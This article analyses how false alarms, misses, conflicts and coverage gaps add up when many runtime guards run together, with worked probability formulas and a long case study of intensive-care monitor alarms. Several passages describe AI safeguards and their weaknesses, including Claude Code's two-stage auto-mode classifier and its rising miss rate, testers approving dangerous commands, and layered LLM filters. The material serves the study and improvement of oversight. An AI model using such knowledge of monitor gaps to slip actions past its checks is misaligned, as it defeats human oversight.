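# Combining many runtime guards: false alarms, conflicts and gaps

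## How errors add up when separate guards are combined

A runtime guard checks a running system and can warn, block an action or correct it. Examples include a bedside monitor that sounds when a patient's oxygen level drops, the pressure switch that shuts down a boiler, the collision-warning unit in an airliner and the classifier that screens a chatbot's answer before the user sees it. Different fields call them monitors, alarms, filters, interlocks or gates, but they all examine a case and either fire or do not fire. Engineers mostly design and test guards one at a time, while hospitals, refineries, airlines and AI companies run many of them together. Guards that each passed their own test can still perform badly as a set.

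### Two errors and four problems

A guard's false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases on which it fires, and its miss rate is the share of harmful cases on which it does not fire. The detection rate is one minus the miss rate. *No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025), which deals with filters around language models, calls misses "residual risk" and counts false alarms as part of "usability loss", along with the delay that checking adds.

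People who answer alarms care more about precision, the share of alarms that are correct. Precision depends on both error rates and on the base rate, which is how common the harmful condition is among the cases checked. A guard's designer can measure the error rates in a laboratory, but the base rate depends on where the guard is deployed.

Running many guards together creates four problems, with different causes and remedies. The first is accumulated false alarms, whose total can be intolerable even when each guard raises only a few. The second is human disregard. People who see many alarms that need no action stop looking closely at them, so the detection rate on paper no longer matches how many problems are caught in practice. The third is conflicting corrective actions, which can occur when guards do more than warn. One guard may halt a robot arm whenever a person comes near, while another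 keeps the arm moving so that it does not drop its load. Each guard follows its specification, but the arm cannot do both. The fourth is coverage gaps, which are hazards that no guard checks, even though each guard works as specified. If one program checks a prescription against the patient's allergies and another checks it against the patient's kidney function, neither detects a dangerous interaction between two drugs.

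People can come to ignore most of the warnings they see. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment on Claude Code, a programming agent that used to ask its user for approval before running most commands. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work through coding sessions and, partway through each, replaced one permission prompt with a prompt for a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused it in 143 cases (13.6%). They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after fifty or more earlier prompts. The testers were not working on their own code, which may have made them careless, and Anthropic was arguing for an automated replacement, but neither fact explains the decline within sessions as easily. An approval prompt is in effect a guard that fires on nearly everything, so the experiment shows how people respond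 when false alarms become very frequent.

### When any one guard may fire

In the most common arrangement several guards watch the same case, and one of them firing is enough to raise the alarm. Suppose that each has a false alarm rate p, and suppose for the moment that they err independently, so that a false alarm from one gives no information about the others. On a harmless case a single guard stays silent with probability 1 − p. All n guards stay silent with probability (1 − p)^n. In every other event at least one fires, so the false alarm rate of the set is

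1 − (1 − p)^n

Ten guards that each have a 1% false alarm rate will together raise a false alarm on 1 − 0.99^10, or 9.6%, of harmless cases. Fifty such guards do so on 39.5%, and sixty-nine on just over half. If the guards have different rates, the combined rate is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), which is close to the sum of the rates when that sum is small. To hold a set of ten guards to a combined rate of 1%, the designer has to bring each guard down to about 0.1%.

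Designers accept the extra false alarms because combining guards also reduces misses. A harmful case gets through only if every guard misses it, so if the guards are independent, their miss rates multiply. Böttcher, D’Orsogna and Chou (2025), in *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making*, calculate the effect for three rapid COVID-19 tests. On their own, the tests detect 74.8%, 68.1% and 68.7% of infections, with false alarm rates of 0.3%, 1.0% and zero. If a positive on any of the three counts as a positive, detection rises to 97.5% and the false alarm rate to only 1.3%. These combined figures assume that the tests are independent, which Böttcher and colleagues warn may not be true.

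The formula is the same whether n guards check one case or one guard checks n times. If a guard wrongly fires on 0.1% of harmless steps, an AI agent that takes 100 steps has a 9.5% chance of at least one false alarm. The best data on this kind of repetition come from medical screening. In *Estimating the lifetime risk of a false positive screening test result*, White and Algeri (2023) took the tests that a US expert panel recommends for five cancers and six sexually transmitted diseases, estimated each test's false alarm rate from 116 studies, and applied the formula over a lifetime of appointments. The false alarm rate is 4.9% for a mammogram and 5.0% for a Pap test. A healthy woman in their lowest-risk group who attends every recommended screening has an 85.5% chance of at least one false positive, compared with 38.9% for a healthy man in the corresponding group. Breast and cervical screening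 account for most of the difference.

White and Algeri assume that every round is independent of the last, which probably makes their figures somewhat too high. *The cumulative false-positive rate in colorectal cancer screening* instead simulates a population from age 50 to 74. With a test that gives 2% false positives, about 18% of people who start out healthy get at least one false positive if they are tested every two years, and about 30% if they are tested every year. Assuming independence gives a roughly similar figure of 22 or 23% for twelve or thirteen tests taken every two years. The simulated figure is presumably lower because some people fall ill or die along the way and can no longer receive a false positive.

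### When guards overlap

Real guards rarely err independently. They may read the same sensor, learn from the same examples or misjudge the same unusual but harmless case. The independence formula then fails, but the combined false-alarm rate still has limits. It is at least the highest single rate, because the set fires whenever any guard does. It is at most the sum of the rates (or 100%, if the sum is larger), because overlap between false alarms can only lower the total. These limits, called the Boole–Fréchet bounds, hold for every pattern of dependence. Ten guards with false-alarm rates of 1% each can have a combined rate anywhere from 1% to 10%.

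The figure for independent guards, 9.6%, is almost at the top of that range. A designer who assumes independence will therefore rarely underestimate the false alarm rate by much, but may greatly overestimate it.

When guards overlap, they raise the same number of false alarms on average, but in fewer cases. Ten guards that each have a 1% false alarm rate will raise 1,000 false alarms on average over 10,000 harmless cases, however much they overlap. Those alarms are spread over 1,000 cases if no two guards flag the same case, but over only 100 cases, with ten alarms each, if all the guards flag the same ones. A nurse or operator will still hear just as many alarms unless the equipment merges those that belong to the same event.

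The same overlap makes a further guard less useful, because a new guard helps only with the harmful cases that the existing ones miss. If one guard misses 20% of harmful cases, adding an independent guard that also misses 20% reduces the combined miss rate to 4%. If the new guard instead misses 70% of the cases that the first one missed, the combined miss rate falls only to 14%.

*A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) gives a real case that shows both effects. In Oxford, 1,309 patients with symptoms took the same stool test for hidden blood twice. The first test gave a false alarm for 129 of the 1,299 who did not have bowel cancer, or 9.9%. If the repeat had been independent of the first test, and a positive on either had counted, the combined false alarm rate would have been 18.9% and detection would have risen from 90% to 99%.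 The false alarm rate was actually 13.6%, because 63 of the patients without cancer tested positive both times. Detection stayed at 90%, because both tests missed the same one of the ten cancers. The repeat therefore added 48 false alarms and found no more cancers. Ten cancers are far too few to pin down a detection rate, but this is roughly what one would expect from giving the same patient the same test twice.

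Evidence on how much AI guards' errors overlap is mixed. In *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026), five language models searched security logs for traces of an attack and produced 37 distinct false alarms. Two models shared one of these, and no three models shared any. A system that accepted a finding from any of the five would therefore have raised nearly as many false alarms as the five models' separate totals added together. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), by contrast, models answering multiple-choice questions often chose the same wrong answer, especially if they were accurate, came from the same developer or shared a base architecture. The different tasks probably explain much of the disagreement, since a multiple-choice question has only a few wrong answers, while a security log has many innocent entries that a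 model could flag. The finding about shared developers is the more practical one for someone choosing guards.

Guards may also overlap to different degrees on harmful and harmless cases. Böttcher and colleagues measured both kinds of overlap for nine COVID-19 antibody tests, taken in pairs. Among infected people, two tests were both positive 1.42 times as often as independence predicts. Among uninfected people, two tests were both negative 0.99 times as often, almost exactly as independence predicts. If those figures are right, the tests tended to detect the same infections but raised false alarms independently, which is the worst combination for anyone who adds a test and treats any single positive as a detection. The 0.99 is weak evidence of independence, though, because false alarm rates between zero and 5% keep the ratio close to 1 whether or not the false alarms overlap.

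Everything so far assumes that each guard sees the same unaltered case. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) shows how badly that assumption can fail. The study stacked seven safeguards around an open-weight language model and set the four with adjustable thresholds so that each blocked 1% of a collection of ordinary instructions. The stack was then tested on harmless prompts, some of them written as counterparts to harmful ones. Combining the safeguards' individual results predicted that the stack would refuse 60% of these prompts, but it refused 83%. A likely reason is that some safeguards alter the prompt or put text in front of it, so later ones judge something other than what the user typed. The thresholds set to block 1% of one collection of harmless text also did not block 1% of another. A false alarm rate applies to a guard on a particular stream of cases,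 so the bounds may be wrong if they use rates measured on a different stream.

### When all guards must agree

The opposite rule raises an alarm only if every guard fires. For independent guards the false alarm rate becomes p^n, which shrinks very fast: two guards at 1% give one false alarm in 10,000 harmless cases. The misses now accumulate instead. If m is each guard's miss rate, a harmful case escapes whenever at least one guard misses it, which happens at a rate of

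1 − (1 − m)^n

If a combined system raises an alarm only when every guard does, two guards with independent errors that each miss 10% will together miss 19%, and ten will miss 65%. The three COVID-19 tests that detected 97.5% of infections when any positive counted would detect only 35% if all three had to be positive.

When every guard must fire to raise an alarm, dependence between guards can change the combined rates only within limits. The combined false alarm rate cannot exceed the smallest single rate, so ten guards at 1% give a rate between zero and 1%. *Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias* notes that the combined detection rate of two guards cannot fall below the sum of their individual rates minus one. Two guards at 90% therefore have a combined detection rate of at least 80%.

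When guards must agree before raising an alarm, overlap between their errors increases false alarms, though it reduces them when any one guard can raise the alarm. In the Oxford data, counting only patients who tested positive twice as positive would have left 63 false alarms among 1,299 patients, or 4.8%. If the errors were independent, the rate would have been less than 1%. Requiring two positive results would have roughly halved the false alarms of a single test, instead of cutting them more than tenfold as independence implies, and would have found eight of the ten cancers instead of nine.

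The automated check that replaced Claude Code's permission prompts blocks an action only if two stages both judge it dangerous. A fast filter flags actions and a slower, more careful stage rechecks them, an arrangement called a cascade. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, by Anthropic, reports that the filter alone would block 8.5% of harmless actions and miss 6.6% of dangerous ones. With both stages, false alarms drop to 0.4% but misses rise to 17%. The false alarm rates were measured on 10,000 real actions and the miss rates on only 52, so the increase in misses is much less certain than the drop in false alarms.

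Voting rules, such as acting when two out of three guards fire, fall between acting when any guard fires and acting only when all of them do. If a common cause misleads several guards at once, the error rates calculated for all of these rules will be off. The best rule depends a good deal on how rare the harm is.

### Rare harms

Take ten guards at 1% again, any of which may fire, with the combined false alarm rate of 9.6%. Give the set a detection rate of 99%, and let one case in 10,000 be harmful. Out of a million cases, 100 are harmful, and the guards catch 99 of them. The other 999,900 are harmless, and the guards fire on about 95,600. So 99 alarms out of some 95,700 are correct, or about one in a thousand. In general, with base rate b, detection rate d and false alarm rate f,

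precision = bd / (bd + (1 − b)f)

Perfect detection would add only one correct alarm to the 99, which a person on duty could not notice. Going back to a single guard with the same detection rate and a 1% false alarm rate would raise precision to about one in a hundred.

That single-guard figure comes from the textbook example that *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) opens its argument with. A patient tests positive for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, and the test is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people. The patient's chance of having the disease is about 1%. Most people guess far higher because they commit the base-rate fallacy, which means they leave out how rare the disease is.

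Axelsson applied the same reasoning to software that searches computer logs for break-ins. In his example, a small network writes a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which leaves traces in about ten records, so only two records in 100,000 should raise an alarm. Even with perfect detection, the false alarm rate must be as low as one in 100,000 for two-thirds of the alarms to be correct. If detection drops to 70%, the share of correct alarms falls only to 58%. If the false alarm rate instead rises to one in 1,000, the share falls to about 2%. Axelsson concluded that the limiting factor in such a system is its ability to suppress false alarms, not its ability to recognize attacks. Several detectors with published results at the time had false alarm rates ten to a thousand times too high, which would have left between one alarm in 10 and one in 1,000 correct.

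The arithmetic is not in dispute, but the inputs are less certain. Axelsson assumed the number of intrusions, treated them as all of one kind, and conceded that an intruder who impersonates a user for days would touch many more records, which would make signs of the intrusion less rare in the data. The claim that operators would stop responding to an alarm that is wrong half the time came from studies of power stations, mills and ships, because nobody had run the experiment in computer security. The claim is easier to believe given that Anthropic's testers let most of the dangerous commands through.

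As a system becomes safer, its guards have fewer harmful cases to catch, so their precision (the share of alarms that are correct) falls even if they treat harmless cases the same way as before. Medical screening shows the same effect. *Performance of a multi-cancer early detection test* describes the NHS-Galleri trial, which offered a blood test for many cancers in three yearly rounds. The rounds produced 303, 257 and 304 false positives, while correct positives fell from 419 to 261 and then 257, most likely because the first round had already found many of the cancers present. Precision fell from 58.0% to 50.4% and then 45.8%.

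In tests of mainstream monitors for AI agents, between 39.4% and 57.9% of alarms concerned safe runs, according to *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026). False alarms would probably make up a larger share in deployment, because test collections usually contain a far larger proportion of unsafe runs than ordinary use does. Raising the threshold would not help much with these monitors, because they gave similar scores to their true and false alarms. Another option is to change the response to alarms. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies as a middle course between acting on every signal, which is expensive, and ignoring signals, which makes the detector useless.

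### Per check, per session or per patient-day

A false alarm rate can look small or large depending on its denominator. The table assumes that one guard wrongly fires on 0.1% of harmless checks and that the checks are independent.

| Unit | Checks in the unit | Units with at least one false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| One check | 1 | 0.1% |
| One request, with ten checks | 10 | 1.0% |
| One session, with ten requests | 100 | 9.5% |
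| One patient-day, with a check every minute | 1,440 | 76% |

Hospitals usually count alarms per patient-day (one patient monitored for one day) instead of recording only whether there was at least one. The guard in the table averages 1.4 false alarms per patient-day. These counts add up exactly across guards and patients, even when alarms overlap, so they measure workload better than the share of sessions with an alarm does. That share is more useful if a single alarm ends the session.

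Axelsson faced the same choice of unit with log records. At a false alarm rate of one in 100,000, the example network produces ten false alarms a day if the unit is a single record, but only one if the unit is an "event" of ten records.

Anthropic's 0.4% false-alarm rate is per action, so if each session had 100 independent checks, about a third of sessions would have at least one wrong block. This is why Claude Code responds to a block by having the agent look for a safer route instead of stopping. Sessions vary in length and false alarms tend to cluster, so the true share could be well below a third. At one customer, Gusto, about 10% of sessions include a block, right or wrong.

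Designers can also limit the false alarm rate for the larger unit, such as a whole run, from the start. *CURA* (2026) describes an alarm for agents that operate a computer, with a threshold set so that at most 10% of successful runs should trigger it. In testing, 6.6% of successful runs triggered the alarm, and it caught 42.3% of failed runs. To keep the same 10% limit with a separate check at each step of a 100-step run, a designer would need a false alarm rate of about 0.1% per step.

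The worst mistakes come from mixing per-check and per-session rates. Suppose that one check in 10,000 concerns something harmful, that a session has 100 checks, and that the guard detects 99% of harm and wrongly fires on 0.1% of harmless checks. About one session in a hundred then contains something harmful, and about 9% of alarms are correct, whether counted by check or by session. Combining the per-session base rate (one in a hundred) with the per-check false alarm rate (one in a thousand) wrongly gives a precision of 91%.

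## Patient monitors in five intensive care units

The monitor beside an intensive care bed runs dozens of guards on the same patient. Some compare a measurement, such as heart rate, blood pressure, breathing rate or blood oxygen, with an upper or lower limit. Others search the electrocardiogram (ECG), a trace of the heart's electrical activity recorded through electrodes on the skin, for abnormal rhythms (arrhythmias). The rest check the equipment and fire when an electrode comes loose or a signal is too noisy to read. Any of them can raise an alarm by itself.

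In 2010 the US press reported the death of a patient whose monitor had raised several low-heart-rate alarms before the heart stopped. Nobody working on the unit that day remembered hearing them, and federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death. Alarm fatigue means that people respond to alarms more slowly, or not at all, after exposure to many that needed no action.

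Two years later Barbara Drew, a nurse scientist at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), designed a study to record every alarm in the university's five adult intensive care units, as a colleague recounts in *An algorithm strategy for precise patient monitoring in a connected healthcare enterprise*. The study covered 77 beds and 461 patients over the 31 days of March 2013. The university's ethics committee waived individual consent, so the study could include every patient admitted. Earlier studies had counted only audible alarms. Drew's team also stored the silent text messages, because nurses see those too and have to decide whether they matter. GE Healthcare, which made the monitors, funded the work, though the results were unfavorable to its product.

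The monitors raised 2,558,760 alarms in the month, about 53 for every hour that a patient was monitored.

### From separate limits to 187 audible alarms a day

Heart rhythm accounted for 45% of the alarms, equipment and signal problems for 31%, and measurements outside their limits for 24%. Most alarms appeared only as text on a screen, because the hospital reserved sound for those it considered clinically important. Even so, 381,560 alarms sounded, which is 187 per occupied bed per day, or about one every eight minutes. A nurse with two patients would hear about one every four minutes, plus any from nearby beds. The average also doesn't show bursts of alarms, which process engineers call alarm floods.

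That total was the unplanned result of separate alarm rules. The hospital's default settings called for an audible alarm if the heart rate left the range of 50 to 130 beats a minute, if arterial pressure left the range of 90 to 160, if blood oxygen fell below 90%, or if the monitor detected no breath. Each rule is reasonable on its own, but a very sick patient may spend all day near several limits and cross them repeatedly.

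One patient had persistent atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, and an average heart rate of 130 to 135, just above the alarm limit. Over six days the rhythm guard fired 15,296 times and the heart-rate guard 15,433 times, or about 211 alarms an hour for a single condition. A nurse could have silenced the first alarm and raised the limit on the second to 150, but nobody did. Drew's team often found default limits in place whether or not they suited the patient, and proposed that the monitor offer the nurse a new limit when they didn't. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses*, a review from November 2026, describes software that prompts nurses in this way.

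Breathing alarms may have contributed even more to the noise. The monitors produced 161,931 of them, or 79 per bed per day, and the hospital's default setting made them audible. If nurses kept that default, breathing alarms made up about two-fifths of all the alarms they heard. The monitor infers breathing from the ECG electrodes, and the trace was often flat in patients who were plainly breathing or on a ventilator. The team did not judge these alarms individually, so the share that were false is unknown.

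The largest group, a third of all alarms, was for premature ventricular contractions, which are extra beats that start in the heart's lower chambers. When hospital monitoring began in the late 1960s, doctors thought these beats led to fatal rhythms and gave drugs to suppress them, so manufacturers built alarms to find the patients who needed the drugs. In 1989 a large trial found more deaths among patients on the drugs than among those on placebo. Doctors stopped giving the drugs for this purpose, but the alarms remained in the monitors. UCSF recorded 854,901 of these alarms in the month, and they were silent by default.

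### Why nine in ten arrhythmia alarms were false

To find out how many alarms were correct, four nurse scientists with doctoral training judged all 12,671 alarms of six arrhythmia types that the hospital considered important enough to be audible. For each alarm, they looked at ten seconds of the ECG in all seven available leads, which view the heart from different angles, and then at the other signals, such as arterial pressure and blood oxygen.

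Annotators used written rules to judge whether each alarm was true or false. An alarm for asystole (a stopped heart) counted as true if arterial pressure dropped to near zero at the same moment or if the medical record documented an arrest. It counted as false if any lead showed a heartbeat, or if a good oxygen signal still showed a pulse at the patient's usual rate. Pairs of annotators rated 300 alarms twice and agreed on 95% of them. Only 15 alarms in the whole collection remained undecided.

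| Alarm | Condition the monitor reports | Alarms | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asystole | No heartbeat for five or six seconds | 792 | 67.0% |
| Ventricular fibrillation | Rapid waves with no distinct beats | 158 | 32.3% |
| Ventricular tachycardia | Six or more beats in a row from the lower chambers, at 100 a minute or faster | 3,861 | 86.8% |
| Accelerated ventricular rhythm | The same, at 50 to 100 a minute | 4,361 | 94.8% |
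| Pause | No heartbeat for three seconds | 2,239 | 87.7% |
| Ventricular bradycardia | Three or more beats from the lower chambers, at 50 a minute or slower | 1,260 | 96.7% |
| All six | | 12,671 | 88.8% |

The last column gives shares of alarms, so it describes precision, which was about 11% overall. The six guards' combined false alarm rate was tiny, at roughly one in every 1,500 ten-second strips over 48,173 hours of monitoring. But they raised a true alarm in only about one strip in 12,000, so false alarms outnumbered true ones eight to one.

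The annotators rated the signal as poor in only about 9% of the false alarms, so poor electrode contact does not seem to explain most of them. Many of the others occurred because the monitor failed to count heartbeats. Manufacturers require a beat to reach a certain height on the ECG, sometimes in more than one lead, so that the monitor does not count smaller waves as beats. Some patients' beats are small in most leads, and the monitor then reports a pause or a stopped heart (asystole). A heartbeat was plainly visible in at least one lead in 91% of the false asystole alarms and 94% of the false pause alarms.

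Other false alarms arose because a pacemaker, or a delay in the heart's electrical conduction, can make normal beats look as though they started in the lower chambers. The monitors had a special mode for patients with pacemakers, but nurses had switched it on for only a third of them. Movement also caused false alarms. A patient brushing their teeth can produce a trace that resembles a lethal rhythm in six of the seven leads, and the one clean lead was often not among the two on the screen.

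One patient, whose heartbeats appeared small in the limb leads, generated 5,725 of the 12,671 alarms, although the monitor could have counted the heartbeats from the chest lead. *Patient characteristics associated with false arrhythmia alarms in intensive care*, a later analysis of the same recording, attributes 6,940 of the alarms, or 55%, to just two patients. It also links false alarms to age over 60, confusion, mechanical ventilation and pacemakers. The overall figure of 89% therefore depends heavily on which patients were in the units that March.

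The patients who most need reliable alarms often get false ones too. *Double Trouble*, another analysis of the 461 patients, found that 211 had no arrhythmia alarms of these six kinds, 167 had only false ones, 12 had only true ones and 71 had both. So 71 of the 83 patients with at least one true alarm also had false alarms, which could cause a nurse to miss the true one.

### Correct alarms that need no action

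A false alarm reports something that is not happening, while a non-actionable alarm may be correct but require no action from the person who hears it. They need different remedies because a better algorithm can remove false alarms but will still report true events that nobody would treat.

In the UCSF data, all 4,361 alarms for accelerated ventricular rhythm were non-actionable, including the 224 that were true, because treatment guidelines recommend no drugs for it in hospital. For ventricular tachycardia, the guidelines advise treating only episodes that last 30 seconds or more or cause symptoms. One patient, whose implanted device ended each episode by itself, accounted for 334 of the 502 true ventricular tachycardia alarms. Of the remaining 168, only 12 were for episodes that lasted at least 30 seconds.

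All 12 of those episodes were life-threatening. They occurred in six patients, of whom five died, three of them with orders not to resuscitate. Waiting for the guideline's threshold would have delayed the alarm for each cardiac arrest by 30 seconds. Drew's team preferred a ten-second wait, which would have removed 85% of the true alarms and kept those a doctor would at least want on record.

Published figures often combine false alarms with true but clinically insignificant ones. *Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses* repeats a common estimate that 85 to 99% of clinical alarms are "false or clinically insignificant". *Robust parameter extraction for decision support using multimodal intensive care data* summarizes an older study that counted them separately. Observers followed 2,942 alarms over 298 monitored hours and judged 86% false, 6% true but irrelevant and 8% significant. Separating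 them takes a great deal of labor. *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets*, from 2025, notes that no public dataset routinely records whether an alarm led to a medical intervention, so developers have little data for training software to filter out non-actionable alarms.

The UCSF study provides less evidence about misses, because its annotators examined alarms and so could not count events that raised none. They found that several alarms preceded each of the 17 cardiac or respiratory arrests that month, which suggests that the monitors missed few catastrophes. Manufacturers deliberately accept many false alarms in exchange for few misses, as *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* (2023) points out, but they cannot control how nurses respond.

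### How alarm load affects the response

Christopher Bonafide, a pediatrician at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, put video cameras in patients' rooms to measure this. His first study, published in 2015, found that nearly all alarms on ordinary wards were non-actionable, according to The Hospitalist. It also found that nurses responded more slowly when there had been more non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours, which is consistent with alarm fatigue.

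His second study, described in Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017), covered 100 children and 38 nurses and did not find that effect. The monitors raised 11,745 alarms, of which 50, or about one in 235, were actionable. When an alarm sounded while the nurse was out of the room, the median response time after statistical adjustment was 10.4 minutes. The number of non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours did not affect the response time.

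Response times varied with several other factors. Nurses responded to alarms for lethal arrhythmias in 1.2 minutes, compared with 10.4 for other alarms. They took 5.5 minutes if the patient had already had an alarm that needed intervention, and 10.7 if not. Nurses with one patient took 3.5 minutes, while those with more than two took 10.6. Nurses took 11.7 minutes if the child's family was in the room and 6.3 if the child was alone, presumably because a parent would call for help. Bonafide and his colleagues concluded that nurses judge intuitively how likely an alarm is to mean danger and respond accordingly.

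Not rushing to every alarm is more sensible than the word "fatigue" suggests. A nurse who ran to each one would be wrong 234 times out of 235 and would neglect other patients. But the habit is dangerous because it also delays the response to the one alarm that matters, unless the nurse can recognize it from its type or the patient's history.

The second study does not rule out fatigue that builds up more slowly. HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms* reports the researchers' suggestion that exposure over months or years may matter more than exposure over the last two hours. Nurses with less than a year's experience responded in 4.4 minutes and more experienced ones in 8.8, which fits both that suggestion and the simpler explanation that experienced nurses are better at telling which alarms can wait. Anthropic's testers, who approved more dangerous commands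 as a session went on, were new to the prompts and had not yet formed habits.

In more recent measurements, the short-term effect was a few seconds. Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, recorded 396,011 alarms in three Swedish emergency departments, two of which averaged one every 30 seconds. Staff confirmed half of the high-severity alarms within 11 seconds and half of the low-severity ones within 132 seconds. An additional 128 alarms an hour slowed the response to high-severity alarms by one second, while fewer than five slowed the response to low-severity alarms by as much. If the relationship is linear, going from no alarms to one every 30 seconds would delay the typical response by about one second for high-severity alarms and 25 seconds for low-severity ones. Staff evidently prioritize urgent alarms and let the others wait, though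 confirming an alarm is not the same as going to the patient.

Laboratory experiments can vary the reliability of alarms while holding everything else constant, which no hospital can do. They have repeatedly produced a "cry wolf" effect, in which people respond less to alarms that are often false. In 1995 James Bliss and colleagues reported that most participants answered roughly the share of alarms that they could expect to be true. This is a poor strategy if a missed emergency does far more harm than a wasted response, but people adopt it readily, and doctors who override most prescribing alerts may be doing something similar.

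Psychologists separate two ways of depending on a guard. Compliance means acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance means carrying on with other work while it is silent. In 2007 Stephen Dixon, Christopher Wickens and Jason McCarley tested the expectation that false alarms reduce compliance and misses reduce reliance. Students in their study had to steer a cursor while an imperfect aid monitored some gauges for them. Misses appeared to affect only reliance, but false alarms reduced both, so a guard that raises false alarms may also lose people's trust when it is silent.

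An intensive care monitor misses little, so a nurse can safely turn to another patient while it is silent. But most of its alarms are false, so there is less reason to hurry when it sounds. Any remedy that delays or removes alarms makes the silence somewhat less trustworthy, and nurses who have learned to rely on it may not notice the change.

The 2010 death makes it hard to doubt that alarm fatigue harms patients, but this evidence does not establish how many it harms or kills. Investigators who look back from a death will nearly always find ignored alarms, because ignored alarms are also common among patients who recover. Comparing busy units with quiet ones does not help much, because sicker patients set off more alarms, die more often and get faster attention. The exposure and the outcome also lack agreed measures. Michels, Gilbert and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm fatigue in healthcare*,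 found no harmonized definition of alarm fatigue, and *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* notes that researchers lack evidence on how strongly it depends on alarm load.

### Wider limits, longer delays and fresh electrodes

The simplest remedy is to change the alarm settings. After its study, UCSF replaced the audible alarm for accelerated ventricular rhythm with a silent message. It expected this change to remove more than 4,000 audible alarms a month from its adult intensive care units. The hospital lost very little by silencing the alarm, because it doesn't lead to any treatment.

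Changing the limits on blood oxygen is riskier. Mammone (2014), in *Effect of Nursing Interventions on Physiologic Monitor Alarm Rates*, tested a change in two neurological intensive care units at UCSF, with 429 patients over two 31-day periods. In the second period, one unit lowered its oxygen limit from 90% to 88% and made the monitor wait 15 seconds instead of five before sounding. Oxygen alarms fell from 0.85 to 0.30 per patient-hour in that unit and rose from 0.81 to 0.90 in the comparison unit. An earlier calculation from stored data had predicted that the longer delay alone would remove 70% of such alarms, so the 65% drop is about as expected.

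The total number of audible alarms fell only from 6.73 to 6.25 an hour, a difference that chance could explain. Removing 0.55 oxygen alarms an hour would by itself have brought the total down to 6.18, so the many other alarms sounded about as often as before. A hospital that wants a quieter unit would have to repeat the exercise for a whole series of limits, and check each time what it might be missing.

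Mammone also tested electrode care in the same unit. Nurses were supposed to prepare the skin with fine abrasive paper and apply fresh, higher-quality electrodes every day, and they did so about 85% of the time. Critical arrhythmia alarms did not fall, nor did the share that were false. Alarms for noisy signals fell by similar amounts in both units. The rate of all arrhythmia alarms dropped from 14.1 to 5.4 an hour in the treated unit, but it varied so much between patients that a few unusual ones could have produced the difference. The failure is not very surprising if poor signal quality causes only 9% of false arrhythmia alarms.

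Mammone called the oxygen change safe, but the trial had too few cardiopulmonary arrests to rule out a substantial increase in risk. Between the six months before the change and the six months after it, arrests fell from four to two in the treated unit and from three to one in the comparison unit. Mammone described the trial as randomized, but with only one unit in each group, randomization could not even out the differences between the units.

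Other hospitals report similar reductions with similar gaps. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management*, a review from August 2026, includes a non-randomized US study in which adjusting heart-rate and breathing limits by 15% was followed by 43% fewer non-actionable alarms, without apparent harm to patients. In *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* (2026), a newborn unit in Kenya recorded 565,413 alarms, of which 87% lasted 30 seconds or less. A longer delay before the alarm sounds would silence most of them, but the recording cannot show whether any of the short episodes were clinically important. Reducing alarms may also not relieve alarm fatigue among staff. *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service*, a 2016 pilot in one intensive care unit, concluded that changing the defaults and training the nurses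 was not enough to improve it.

Worse, muting can suppress correct alerts. Many hospitals let staff silence repeated alerts from software that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) modeled the effect of muting on one widely studied type of alert. Patients who later developed sepsis often set off alerts too early, and were more likely to do so than other patients. Muting those early alerts also suppressed the later ones, which would have come at the right time. With muting, the measure of how well the alerts separated septic from other patients fell to 0.53, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

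### Checking one signal against another

If the ECG shows a stopped heart while arterial pressure still rises and falls with each beat, the ECG is wrong. An algorithm can compare the two signals, as the UCSF annotators did, and suppress the alarm. This is a form of the rule that every guard must agree, and as usual with that rule, some real events are missed. *Reduction of false alarms in the intensive care unit* describes one such algorithm, which suppressed 59.7% of false arrhythmia alarms. It also suppressed 9.4% of true ventricular tachycardia alarms, but no true alarms of other types.

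As a rough illustration, the same percentages applied to the UCSF alarms would leave about 4,530 false alarms and 1,360 true ones. Precision would double from 11% to 23%, so about three in four alarms would still be false, and the algorithm would have silenced about 47 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia. The algorithm also needs a pressure signal from a catheter in an artery, which was available for only 28% of the UCSF alarms. Using all seven ECG leads, as Drew's team recommended, would require no new sensor and would directly address the false asystole and pause alarms.

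Newer software is designed to learn how signals relate to each other. *Performance evaluation of ARIMA, VAR, ANN, GRU, and LSTM* (2026) simulated alarms on stored intensive care records and found that a neural network's false alarm rate was 38.4% lower than that of fixed limits. The network detected 84.6% of the events, so it missed about 15%. The simulation did not include nurses' responses, and its developers say that hospitals should not use the method before a trial on actual patients.

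### What trials have measured

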